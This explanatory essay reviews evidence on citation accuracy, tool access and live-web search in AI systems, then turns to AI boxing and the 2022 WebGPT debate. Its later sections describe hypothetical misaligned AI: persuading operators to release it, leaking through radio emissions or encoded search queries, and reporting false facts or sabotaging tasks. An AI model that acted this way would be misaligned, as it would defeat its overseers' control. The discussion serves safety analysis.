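Newer audits examine deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used a program to open about 23,000 links from ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. When a link failed, the program looked for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine and counted the link as invented if there was none. The rate of invented links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%, though some of these pages may have existed but never been archived.

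Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. Google's agent accounts for the whole gap. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so long research doesn't have to produce more invented links.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the consultancy PwC, also checked citation support, testing 14 models on research questions. A judge model compared each claim with the cited page, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

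The paper calls this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures citation support. The test is also strict. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage, even if it was meant only for the last one. The paper describes 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30 questions, or a small multiple of 30.

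The researchers then varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

At least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every setting, so the loss came almost entirely from what the models wrote about those pages. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, meaning that a model with many pages in its input confuses which information came from which page. Alternatively, more research may lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that more searching made the reports less true or less useful, because a long report can contain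 more supported claims than a short one even if a smaller share of its claims are supported.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, shows most clearly that a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for. Of 4,863 citations from agents working on the questions, only about 35, or 0.7%, were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. A checker that tested only whether references exist would have passed nearly all 4,863. In HALLUHARD, search also reduced invented references far more than unsupported content.

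Few audits examine whether the sources are trustworthy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) scored 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025, rating each out of 20 for how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective it was. ChatGPT and Claude averaged 15.48, and Tencent's Hunyuan averaged 11.65. Qwen came second for authority but last for relevance and accuracy. This may be because the researchers gave references that didn't exist the lowest marks for relevance and accuracy, but judged their authority from details such as the supposed publisher. An invented article in a respected journal could therefore still score well for authority.

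### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also answer correctly without finding a page that supports its answer. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested the same GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard questions from SealQA with each of three commercial search services. Each service returned links with short extracts, and the agent could then open pages. A second model, Kimi K2.6, judged whether each extract or page contained enough to answer the question.

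| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with enough evidence before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with enough evidence at any point | 33 | 24 | 19 |

The agent answered correctly almost equally often with each service. But Brave's extracts gave it enough evidence for nearly twice as many questions as the others' did, partly because Brave returned about three times as much text per question as Firecrawl.

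With Firecrawl, the agent gave 26 correct answers but saw enough evidence for only 19 questions. So for at least seven of its correct answers, no single page it saw established the answer. The agent may have remembered those answers, guessed them or combined several pages, and the judge may have missed some evidence. One of the paper's two authors checked 180 of the judge's decisions without seeing which service they concerned, and agreed with 94% of the clear cases.

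These answers are a problem for citations in particular. If a model has to cite a source for an answer it didn't get from a page, it will probably cite the most closely related page, and the reader will find a true claim next to a source that doesn't support it.

### How often readers check

Most readers don't open the sources an AI summary cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI summary, and they clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

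The researchers counted at most three sources per summary and collected the summaries in April, after the browsing, so they may have missed some clicks. Some people may also have checked a summary by clicking on an ordinary result. Many searches probably didn't need checking, since a mistake about, for example, a film's running time matters little. But 1% is so low that these problems are unlikely to change the conclusion.

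People check references more when the task calls for it, but still not often. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students checked references most with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction stayed high even with chatbots whose references were poor.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 303 people. A citation counted as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which revealed the page's address. By this generous standard, participants checked 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. Fewer than half of the participants who saw citations checked any.

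### How citations change trust

Ding and colleagues let participants ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, which for some participants were random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and the paper reports that even random ones did, though less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

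Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust. Participants trusted answers whose random citations they had checked (7.55) about as much as answers with no citations (7.73). This would make sense if checking removed the undeserved trust that random citations add, but participants checked only a small number of these answers.

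In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults saw AI-written answers from Google on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links raised participants' trust and their willingness to share the answers as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The two experiments' results may differ because a random link from someone else's question can look out of place, while an invented link on the right subject doesn't.

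Citations can also affect which answers people prefer. *Search Arena* (2025) and *SciArena* (2025) collect people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Search Arena*, irrelevant citations increased an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones did, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. In *SciArena*, which covers questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging research answers also marked them down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. People who know a field, or who expect to use the references, may look at them more carefully.

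This matters for Hilton's hope because developers train models on such preferences. If the people who compare answers reward irrelevant citations as much as supporting ones, models will learn to add citations but not to support their claims.

### When people's checks catch errors

Trust ratings don't show whether citations lead people to wrong conclusions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured this more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, and varied whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included clickable sources.

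Explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a useful citation should. Participants also reported more confidence when they had sources, so higher confidence doesn't always mean more mistakes.

The setting favoured checking because participants had a definite question to answer, a reason to get it right, and sources from real AI products. Li and Aral instead asked participants how much they trusted an answer, without asking them to find out whether it was correct. It can therefore be true both that links make an answer seem more credible and that they help people who use them to look for mistakes.

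Longer answers are probably harder to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people verifying data that an AI tool had extracted from documents, and found preliminary evidence that they relied on the tool inappropriately more often when the answers were complex. Professionals may also check only part of what matters. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study, one doctor preferred Perplexity because it listed its sources. The doctor could spot an unreliable website from the list, but would have to open the page to find out whether it supported the claim.

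Other people who check the work can still catch errors that readers miss. Rao and colleagues mention a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a conference submission that was withdrawn after reviewers found AI-generated references. One careful reader can protect many others when an answer becomes a public document, but only the user sees most chatbot conversations.

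### Automated checking

Software can check every citation, and it is best at detecting dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which tests links and looks for archived copies. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate breakdown of the final answers, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links appeared to be invented, so its 0.6% figure may be slightly too low. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

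Software must be able to interpret text to check whether a cited paper supports a claim. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a group of AI agents that write and check research papers, includes a citation auditor. Its developers changed some citations to point to the wrong paper. For example, they made a sentence about robust loss functions cite a paper on a different technique, loss correction. In three separate runs, the auditor flagged all the altered citations, with no false alarms about the others. Because the developers planted these errors, the result doesn't establish how many naturally occurring errors, such as claims that slightly overstate a paper's finding, the auditor would catch.

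Automated checkers can also create errors. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a sample of AI survey papers were fabricated. When the researchers read the references from the papers' source files, the rate was about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fabrications came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

This problem is hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches every fabricated reference but wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among 10,000 references, 14 of them fabricated, it would flag the 14 and about 100 real ones, so only 12% of its warnings would be correct. Unsupported claims are more common at the rate in *OpenBioRQ*. A checker with the same accuracy would flag 159 bad citations and about eight good ones out of 1,000, so 95% of its warnings would be correct.

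Even so, automated checks can find errors that authors, reviewers and editors have missed. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, reported in *The Lancet*. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 published papers. That is about one for every 24,000 references the researchers verified, too few for people to find by hand at a reasonable cost.

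### When citations reduce mistaken beliefs

Citations make errors cheaper to find, but they also make unchecked errors more believable. Suppose readers accept a share *a* of false claims when an answer has no citations. With citations, they catch a share *c* by checking, and accept a share *a* + *t* of the rest, where *t* is the effect of the extra trust. Citations reduce the number of false claims that readers accept if

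(1 − *c*)(*a* + *t*) < *a*, or *c* > *t* / (*a* + *t*)

In an invented example, readers accept 70% of false claims without citations, and citations raise that to 75% before any checking. Citations then help only if readers catch more than about 6.7% of false claims. A casual searcher who catches 1% would accept about 74% with citations, slightly more than without them. A lawyer who catches half would accept 37.5%. The trust experiments don't measure the share of false claims readers catch in this form. The calculation also leaves out that search often reduces the number of false claims in the answer.

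An automated checker can raise *c* without effort from the reader, but only for errors it can detect. If a propagandist publishes a false story for chatbots to find, a citation to it passes both a link check and a support check, because the link works and the story supports the claim.

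## How much of the gain needs a connection to the open internet

A program that tests whether a cited link works needs an internet connection, unlike one that adds up sales figures. The tools used in experiments also differ in whether they need a connection, so what the results imply about models without internet access depends on what each model could reach.

### A ladder of access

A model can have one of five levels of access. At the first, it has only its weights. At the second, it also has an interpreter with no network connection, so it can calculate but can't look anything up. At the third, it can consult a fixed corpus, which can sit on the same machine as the model. At the fourth, it can search the live web and open pages, but only to read them. At the fifth, it can also write, send messages or buy things.

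The table places the main paired experiments on the ladder.

| Access | Experiment | Measure | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter, no network needed | PAL | Word problems with large numbers solved | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Fixed corpus | Lewis and colleagues | Claims labelled correctly | 64.0% | 72.5% |
| Fixed corpus | Xie and colleagues | Answerable questions right | 55.5% | 68.8% |
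| Live web, read only | HALLUHARD, Claude Opus 4.5 | Average failure rate (lower is better) | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Live web, read only | SealQA, GPT-5 | Questions right | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| Live web, read only | SealQA, DeepSeek-R1 | Questions right | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Write, send or buy | None | – | – | – |

Necula's Eurostat experiment belongs on the fourth rung even though its tool was an interpreter, because the programs fetched live data.

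Some set-ups allow only limited access to the web. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, runs the agent's programs in a sandbox with no network access, but provides separate web tools that search a snapshot of material from before a cutoff date. To check whether later information leaked through, the developers had a model forecast 150 prediction-market questions whose outcomes were already known. With the snapshot, the model did about as well as the market's prices at the cutoff. With only a filter on publication dates, it beat the market because later information had got through.

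### Can a fixed corpus replace the live web?

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared a stored collection with Google Search. Their collection has 639 million documents, including filtered web pages, Wikipedia, books, academic papers and discussion forums. Full vectors for its 1.9 billion passages would take more than five terabytes of memory, so the system first searches compressed vectors, which fit on one large machine, and then reranks the best candidates with more exact vectors.

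The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, exam-style questions on subjects from law to graduate-level physics. It averaged 48.3% without retrieval, 51.3% with Google and 55.1% with the stored collection. The gain also depended on which documents were searched. With a simpler search method, the average rose to 49.4% with Wikipedia alone and 52.2% with the whole collection.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Google. Exam questions appear all over the web, so the researchers deleted retrieved paragraphs that might reveal the answers, and they filtered web pages more strictly than stored ones. Many web pages also failed to load. Without the filter, Google's score on MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, rose from 42.8% to 46.4%, still well below the collection's 53.1%. With a stronger model, QwQ 32B, the two methods tied at 63.1% on graduate-level science questions, up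 from 58.1% without retrieval, and Google scored slightly higher on competition mathematics.

A good collection can therefore match Google on the settled academic knowledge that exams test. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models gained little accuracy from searching the live web instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia.

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built a system solely to answer questions about scientific literature. It draws on a store of 45 million open-access papers and reviews its own drafts. UW-Madison Data Science's summary of the work, also titled *OpenScholar*, reports that GPT-4o without retrieval invented citations 78% to 90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

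Sixteen experts with PhD-level training also compared answers. They found OpenScholar's answers more helpful than those written by experts about 50% to 70% of the time, according to Nature Asia (2026). This is weaker evidence of reliability because longer answers had an advantage. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths of 706 and 1,447 words for OpenScholar's reviews and 424 for the experts'. Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary puts OpenScholar 6.1% ahead of GPT-4o on correctness, but some of that lead may come from the self-review. The full system can also fetch papers through an online index and a web search, so its results don't test a fixed corpus alone.

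Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, adapted the web research test BrowseComp to use a fixed corpus. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that take a long search to answer. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 provided no evidence and 137 because they couldn't download at least one page. Student annotators checked the rest and approved 830. The researchers then added related but unhelpful pages from Google searches, bringing the corpus to 100,195 documents.

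GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a keyword search of this corpus and 70.1% with a search that compares vectors. The older GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% and 35.4% with the same searches, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the supporting pages. So even when a corpus contains the answers, a model's score depends heavily on the quality of the search.

However, Chen and colleagues had the live web and the answer key when they chose the pages. Similarly, *OpenResearcher* (2026), which provides an offline search engine of 15 million documents for generating training examples, includes pages found by searching the web for each question together with its answer. Neither project tests whether someone storing pages in advance would have stored the right ones.

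Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, came closer to testing this. They used a corpus of 553 million documents that other researchers had assembled for training language models, without these questions in mind. They could verify only 80 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions against it, and they edited more than half of those. That count overstates how much the corpus lacked, because they required evidence for every detail and for ruling out rival answers, and searched for it only by keyword.

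The final benchmark has 423 questions, including some from three other test sets. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 79% of them correctly from memory and 92% with access to the corpus, so its failures fell from 89 to 34. On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 85.0%. When the researchers gave the model the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had missed, it answered 32 correctly. These figures come from a single run, and the benchmark includes only questions that the corpus could answer. They are good evidence that a current model benefits from a large fixed corpus, but they don't measure how often such a corpus contains what a user needs.

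### What a fixed corpus cannot supply

When a corpus lacks the supporting evidence, searching it can be worse than not searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an experiment that removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus corpus and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models had answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly from memory at least once in four attempts. When they searched the depleted corpus, the average fell to 6.2%. This is close to a worst case, since a real corpus would rarely lack all the evidence and keep all the distractions.

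A fixed corpus also can't cover events that happened after it was collected. The main benchmark in *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With live search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%. The question writers chose obscure recent facts, so the gain is much larger than it would be for ordinary questions.

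How quickly a corpus goes out of date depends on the question. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes by how soon their answers change, from within an hour to never. The chemical symbol for gold stays the same, while the US president usually changes every few years. For 28% of the questions, the rate of change depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but not between them. Language models assigned the labels, and human annotators agreed with the exact class for 76% of a sample.

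Answers to financial questions can go out of date within a day. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about figures such as prices and interest-rate spreads, and a program recalculated the answers daily from a professional data service. Over three consecutive days, 70% of the answers changed. Most answers were wrong a day later, even allowing for small numerical differences. These rates are high partly because the researchers excluded data that never change.

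Live web access didn't guarantee a current answer. Six models with ordinary web search got 70.9% to 76.7% of the financial questions right. The web mixes old and new figures, and different sources define the same measure differently. The data service held all the reference answers, so a model with a read-only connection to it would not have needed the rest of the internet.

A model needs a connection to a particular system to answer questions about its current state, such as whether a server is running or how much stock a warehouse holds. An archive can't answer these questions, and the open web usually can't either. A sensor or a regularly copied log may be enough of a connection.

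People can also bring new documents into an isolated system every day. This would supply most major news without letting the model send queries to the internet. It would miss pages that nobody thought to copy and work badly for prices that change by the minute.

### What leaves the system when a model reads

Even a read-only connection sends information out. A search query goes to the company that runs the search engine. When a model opens a page, the website's server receives the page's address and can record the time of the request and where it came from.

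A query can carry a surprising amount of information. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can encode

10 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 133 bits

which is enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Some websites also do something when a visitor opens a link, such as confirm a subscription, so the line between reading and acting isn't perfectly sharp.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much private information an agent's web queries reveal by accident. Most of its 1,001 research tasks require the agent to switch between private company documents and public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to infer private facts. In one example, an agent searched for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, then used the 15% figure it found in a query for the next question. The queries seem harmless separately, but together they reveal the retailer's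 growth.

The table shows results for a small agent, Qwen3-4B. A task counts as a leak if the observer recovered at least part of a private fact.

| | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Also trained to avoid revealing queries | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the agent for task success made the leaks worse, partly because the agent searched more. The privacy training removed most of them, and the agent still solved nearly as many tasks. A warning in the original model's prompt was much less effective and left leaks in 25.5% of tasks.

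The leak rates are close to a worst case because the tasks encourage leaks and the observer sees every query in order. They also depend on the judge. On a set of 100 tasks, the main judge flagged leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained agent's attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged them in 14.3%. Privacy training greatly reduced leaks by either judge's count.

An agent's choice of page can be just as revealing. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents that learned something private on one website and then carried out a task on another. Their actions revealed the information in 61.1% of sessions, even though the user had told them not to disclose it. In one scenario, agents that had read about the user's union affiliation chose the matching route through the second site in 90.3% of sessions. A site's access log records such choices.

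Neither study tested a model that was trying to leak information through its queries. Such a model could make its queries much harder to interpret. Searching a fixed corpus on the user's own machine prevents this kind of leak, because the queries never leave the machine.

### Which limits the evidence counts against

A developer could block every outgoing message, payment and page request and still keep the gains from offline interpreters and fixed corpora. These methods don't need an internet connection, though the researchers' computers may have had one. The gains are therefore evidence against denying a model all tools and documents, but not against strict limits on outward action.

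The live-web experiments are evidence against cutting a model off from current information. Their searches had to send queries and page requests out of the system, which a ban on all outgoing traffic would have prevented. Banning only posting, logging in and paying would not have changed the results.

Outward action may sometimes make an answer more reliable. For example, an agent could email a paper's author about an unclear method or restart a server to see whether that fixes a fault. None of the paired experiments measured this benefit, so they don't show how much a ban on outward action would reduce reliability.

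## Whether the results refute the claim that isolation makes AI safe

Writers who recommend isolation often want to keep an AI from receiving outside information as well as from acting on the outside world. Most of them worry less about wrong answers than about an AI that works against the people who run it. Whether the experiments refute these writers depends on exactly what they claim.

### What the early writers said about boxing

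The best-known account is in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people. John Danaher, an academic who writes on technology and ethics, summarised its chapter on control for IEET, a think tank. The book describes two forms of boxing. Physical containment limits what the machine can do to its surroundings, for instance by giving it no robot arms. Informational containment limits the information that goes in and out. At the extreme, people would type questions and the machine could answer only yes or no.

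Bostrom acknowledges that a contained machine is less useful and that the people paying for it may not accept this. A box can also have holes that nobody thought of. For example, a computer can produce radio waves by moving electrons in its circuits, so it may need a metal enclosure that blocks them. A person has to receive the machine's answers, and a clever machine could persuade that person to let it out. According to Danaher's summary, Bostrom thinks perfect isolation is virtually impossible because any contact with people compromises it, and he fears that a box could give its builders a false sense of security.

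Keeping a machine ignorant has similar problems. Developers could restrict its data to, say, peptide chemistry, but a very capable system might infer a great deal from a narrow set of facts. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds that an uncontrolled AI built by someone less careful may overtake a controlled one. The guide also quotes a less worried reviewer, Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simple measures such as shutting down the power station that supplies the machine.

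In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They concluded that developers should always use physical methods of control but that these methods can't ensure safety. They also treated an oracle's accuracy and its containment as separate problems, so an oracle could be perfectly contained and still give wrong answers.

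### Three versions of the claim

No serious author seems to defend the sufficiency claim, which is that an isolated AI system is safe. Bostrom doubts that a perfect box is possible, and Armstrong and colleagues call the results of their search for control methods generally discouraging. The nearest thing to a defence is a reader's comment under *Superintelligence 13*. The reader proposed an AI that had never learned about computers, weapons or genetics, and expected it to pose no risk because it would be so ignorant of advanced technology, but still wanted tripwires that would shut it down if it got around the restrictions. The sufficiency claim may be common because writers on confinement tend to ask whether a box would hold and say little about what else could go wrong if it did.

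Nobody seems to have claimed that isolation always makes an AI system safer. Armstrong and colleagues come closest when they write that physical methods of control "should be implemented in all cases", but they were writing about oracles that might become more intelligent than people, not about chatbots that answer medical questions.

The containment claim is that a highly capable, misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is less dangerous in isolation than with access. Armstrong and colleagues defend this claim, giving reasons to think that an oracle is safer than an AI free to act, partly because developers have more tools for controlling it. In one respect, the containment claim is the most modest of the three, since it allows that the isolated system may still be very dangerous.

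### The argument from reliability

A critic of isolation could use the experiments on tools to argue as follows:

1. Errors cause harm.
2. Isolated models make more errors.
3. Isolation can therefore add harm.
4. Isolation is therefore not the same thing as safety.

The premise that errors cause harm is true of some errors. A wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it and the mistake matters, as when the New York lawyer cited invented cases in a court filing. The experiments counted wrong answers, unsupported claims and failed programs, and none of the main comparisons measured injury or financial loss. A few harmful errors are enough to make the premise true, but the amount of harm is unknown.

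The premise that isolated models make more errors needs more qualification, because it depends on which levels of access the isolation removes. A model that loses only the internet may still do nearly as well on arithmetic and settled science. Access can also make answers worse. Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions written to attract misleading pages. On recent facts, however, the premise is very strongly supported, because the models in *LiveBrowseComp* could answer almost nothing without live search.

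The inference from more errors to more harm assumes that people would use the isolated system for the same tasks and trust it just as much, which they might not. Hospital staff who know their assistant can't look up current guidance could stop asking it about drug doses, which would prevent the extra errors but also lose the assistant's help with dosing. If they kept asking, the extra errors would reach patients unless someone caught them.

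Even then, isolation might reduce harm overall, because the connection brings risks of its own. The total can be written as

expected harm = wrong answers × share that do harm × average harm + expected harm through the connection

Isolation usually increases the losses from wrong answers and reduces the losses from damage the system does through its connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives a million answers, of which 100,000 are wrong with tools and 200,000 without them. If one wrong answer in 10,000 causes a loss of €50,000, isolation adds ten such losses, or €500,000. If the system could cause at most €5 million of damage through its connection, isolation lowers the total expected loss only when the chance of that damage is above 10%. If it could cause €50 billion of damage, the threshold is one in 100,000.

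Even with all these qualifications, the argument's conclusion that isolation and safety are different things still holds. It refutes the claim that isolation is enough to make AI safe, although that claim was already weak. One harmful wrong answer from an isolated system is enough to refute it, and no paired comparison is needed to know that such answers exist. The experiments also show that the errors are common and that tools would have prevented many of them.

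The universal claim also fails, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. Suppose a hospital's assistant has had no new information since spring, and in autumn the regulator withdraws a drug. The assistant keeps recommending it. A read-only connection to the regulator's database would have prevented the mistake, and an ordinary question-answering model could have done very little damage through it. Isolation added a definite risk here while removing a negligible one. A defender of isolation could say that staff should enter the regulator's notices by hand. That would work, but it would give the assistant outside information, which strict isolation rules out.

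The results do not refute a narrower version of the universal claim, in which isolation means only a ban on outward action. The assistant could still read the database under such a ban, and the experiments provide no evidence that the ban would make its answers worse.

### Two meanings of "safe"

The argument from reliability doesn't count against the containment claim, because "safe" means something different in each. In the experiments, a safer system makes fewer harmful mistakes, whereas for Bostrom it is less able to carry out a hostile plan. NIST's definition of a safe system covers both dangers, but a reduction in one is not evidence of a reduction in the other.

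A hostile system might also use better information to do harm. Search helps an ordinary model by supplying facts it lacks. A misaligned model could find the right fact and then report a different one, or use what it had read to plan something its developers would forbid. The paired comparisons tested models for mistakes, not sabotage, so they can't show whether access would make a hostile system more or less dangerous. Evidence on that has to come from other sources, such as the security incidents of 2026.

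The containment claim is about the harm through the connection in the formula. For a sufficiently capable and misaligned system, that harm could be too large for any plausible reduction in ordinary errors to offset. So someone can accept every result about search and code and still want to keep such a system off the internet.

The claim is still open to other objections. An isolated system communicates with people, so it can affect the world through its answers. If it could persuade its operators to do anything, isolation would offer little protection, but a connected system would be no safer. To argue that isolation increases the danger, a critic has to look at what developers do differently when they rely on it, and the dispute over WebGPT was largely about that.

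### The 2022 dispute over WebGPT

*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022) explains the reasons for building WebGPT. (LM stands for language model, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities.) Hilton took seriously the worry that such projects would encourage other researchers to give AI more access to the outside world, but thought the case for it weak. Hilton argued that as models become more capable, they need less access to cause harm. Light restrictions would therefore add little safety, and restrictions severe enough to bring a meaningful benefit would hinder research to a degree that is hard to justify.

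Hilton preferred to assess the risks before each project and monitor the models, and saw an advantage in discovering bad behaviour while the stakes were low. According to the post, researchers should also think carefully before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world. WebGPT was not trained on such tasks, since it only had to read.

Hilton's post also connects the two meanings of safety. Hilton calls a falsehood negligent if it was unacceptably likely to be false and the model could feasibly have known that. Hilton regards such a falsehood as a failure of alignment, because the model was able to avoid it and didn't. On this view, work on truthful models is practice for aligning more powerful ones. If the practice succeeds, giving today's weak models access could make later, more powerful ones less likely to be hostile. This is Hilton's best reply to the containment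 claim, but it is a hope about research that the accuracy experiments can't confirm.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, disagreed in a discussion later that year. He thought Hilton's premise supported the opposite conclusion. If capable models can do great harm with very little access, he argued, developers have a reason to restrict access more, and the burden on research is a poor excuse for a company whose job is to keep AI safe. He also doubted that only severe restrictions help, since even partial ones make it harder for a model to learn how the world works or how to manipulate people.

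Habryka objected mainly to WebGPT's training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Habryka described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet", and considered this close to the worst direction the field could take. Such training rewards agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal over many steps. It does so in a place where the model's actions can have permanent side effects, since the internet, unlike a simulation, can't be restarted. Habryka did not think that connecting GPT-3 itself was risky, but worried that other researchers would follow with stronger models.

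The description fits WebGPT only loosely. Its best version didn't use reinforcement learning, which had helped only slightly in tests, and not when the system also picked the best of many answers. The browser could only search and follow existing links, so it had few ways to cause lasting effects. However, WebGPT's developers conceded the general point, writing that if a model could fill in web forms and happened to edit Wikipedia to create a reference, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the habit. Habryka's objection is therefore stronger against later agents with more permissions than against WebGPT, the system that prompted it.

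Training a model to search a stored copy of the web would remove part of the problem, because the model couldn't alter the pages that other people read. The training would still reward persistence and planning, so it wouldn't address Habryka's concern about agency. The stored copy would also have to replace the live web from the start, since Habryka agreed that it makes little sense to train a model on the internet, disconnect it and then hope that it is safe.

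Paul Christiano, who had earlier led research at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, defended the project on different grounds. He argued that developers should want "dumber models doing more useful things" rather than smarter models that achieve impressive results with fewer resources. He thought isolating a model made it a little safer but much less useful, and that developers could do better by giving a slightly less intelligent model more freedom to act. He thought most of the risk came from models intelligent enough to deceive people or to pursue goals in ways nobody understands. A model that smart would probably be dangerous without the internet too, he argued, and isolating it would create an unstable situation in which a single leak from the laboratory could be catastrophic.

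Christiano's argument directly challenges the containment claim as a policy. The claim is about the same system with and without access, but Christiano compares an isolated system with the less intelligent one that developers could have built instead. Isolation could make any given machine less dangerous and still be a bad policy if it led developers to build more dangerous machines. Bostrom's worry about false security supports the same objection.

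Habryka's best reply was that access and intelligence can't be treated separately. Training a model to win people's approval through a long series of actions on the web could make it more strategic and more deceptive. If so, a developer who adds a browser to avoid making the model smarter may make it smarter anyway. Christiano answered that WebGPT's rewards came from people's judgements of its answers and browsing, not from distant consequences on the internet that nobody could inspect.

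Another participant rejected the choice between smart boxed models and less smart unboxed ones. They argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that developers might prefer a system that is brilliant at one task and ignorant of everything it would need for a hostile plan. Boxing would let developers control what the system knows. Bostrom's doubts about narrow data apply here, since a system brilliant enough to be worth confining might infer what its developers left out.

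The two sides also disagreed about how much of the risk from OpenAI's activities came from WebGPT. Christiano said the assessment would be different if the share were more than 0.1%. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, given that the project used about 4–5% of the company's research staff. Both numbers were guesses, and they differed partly because Christiano meant the direct risk from the model, while Habryka included its influence on later research and on OpenAI's commercial success. Christiano granted that the best argument against WebGPT was that an appealing demonstration might speed up interest in AI.

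### Whether tools can replace intelligence

Christiano's argument can be stated as a condition. A developer who wants a more useful system can make the model more intelligent or give it more access. Access is the better choice if

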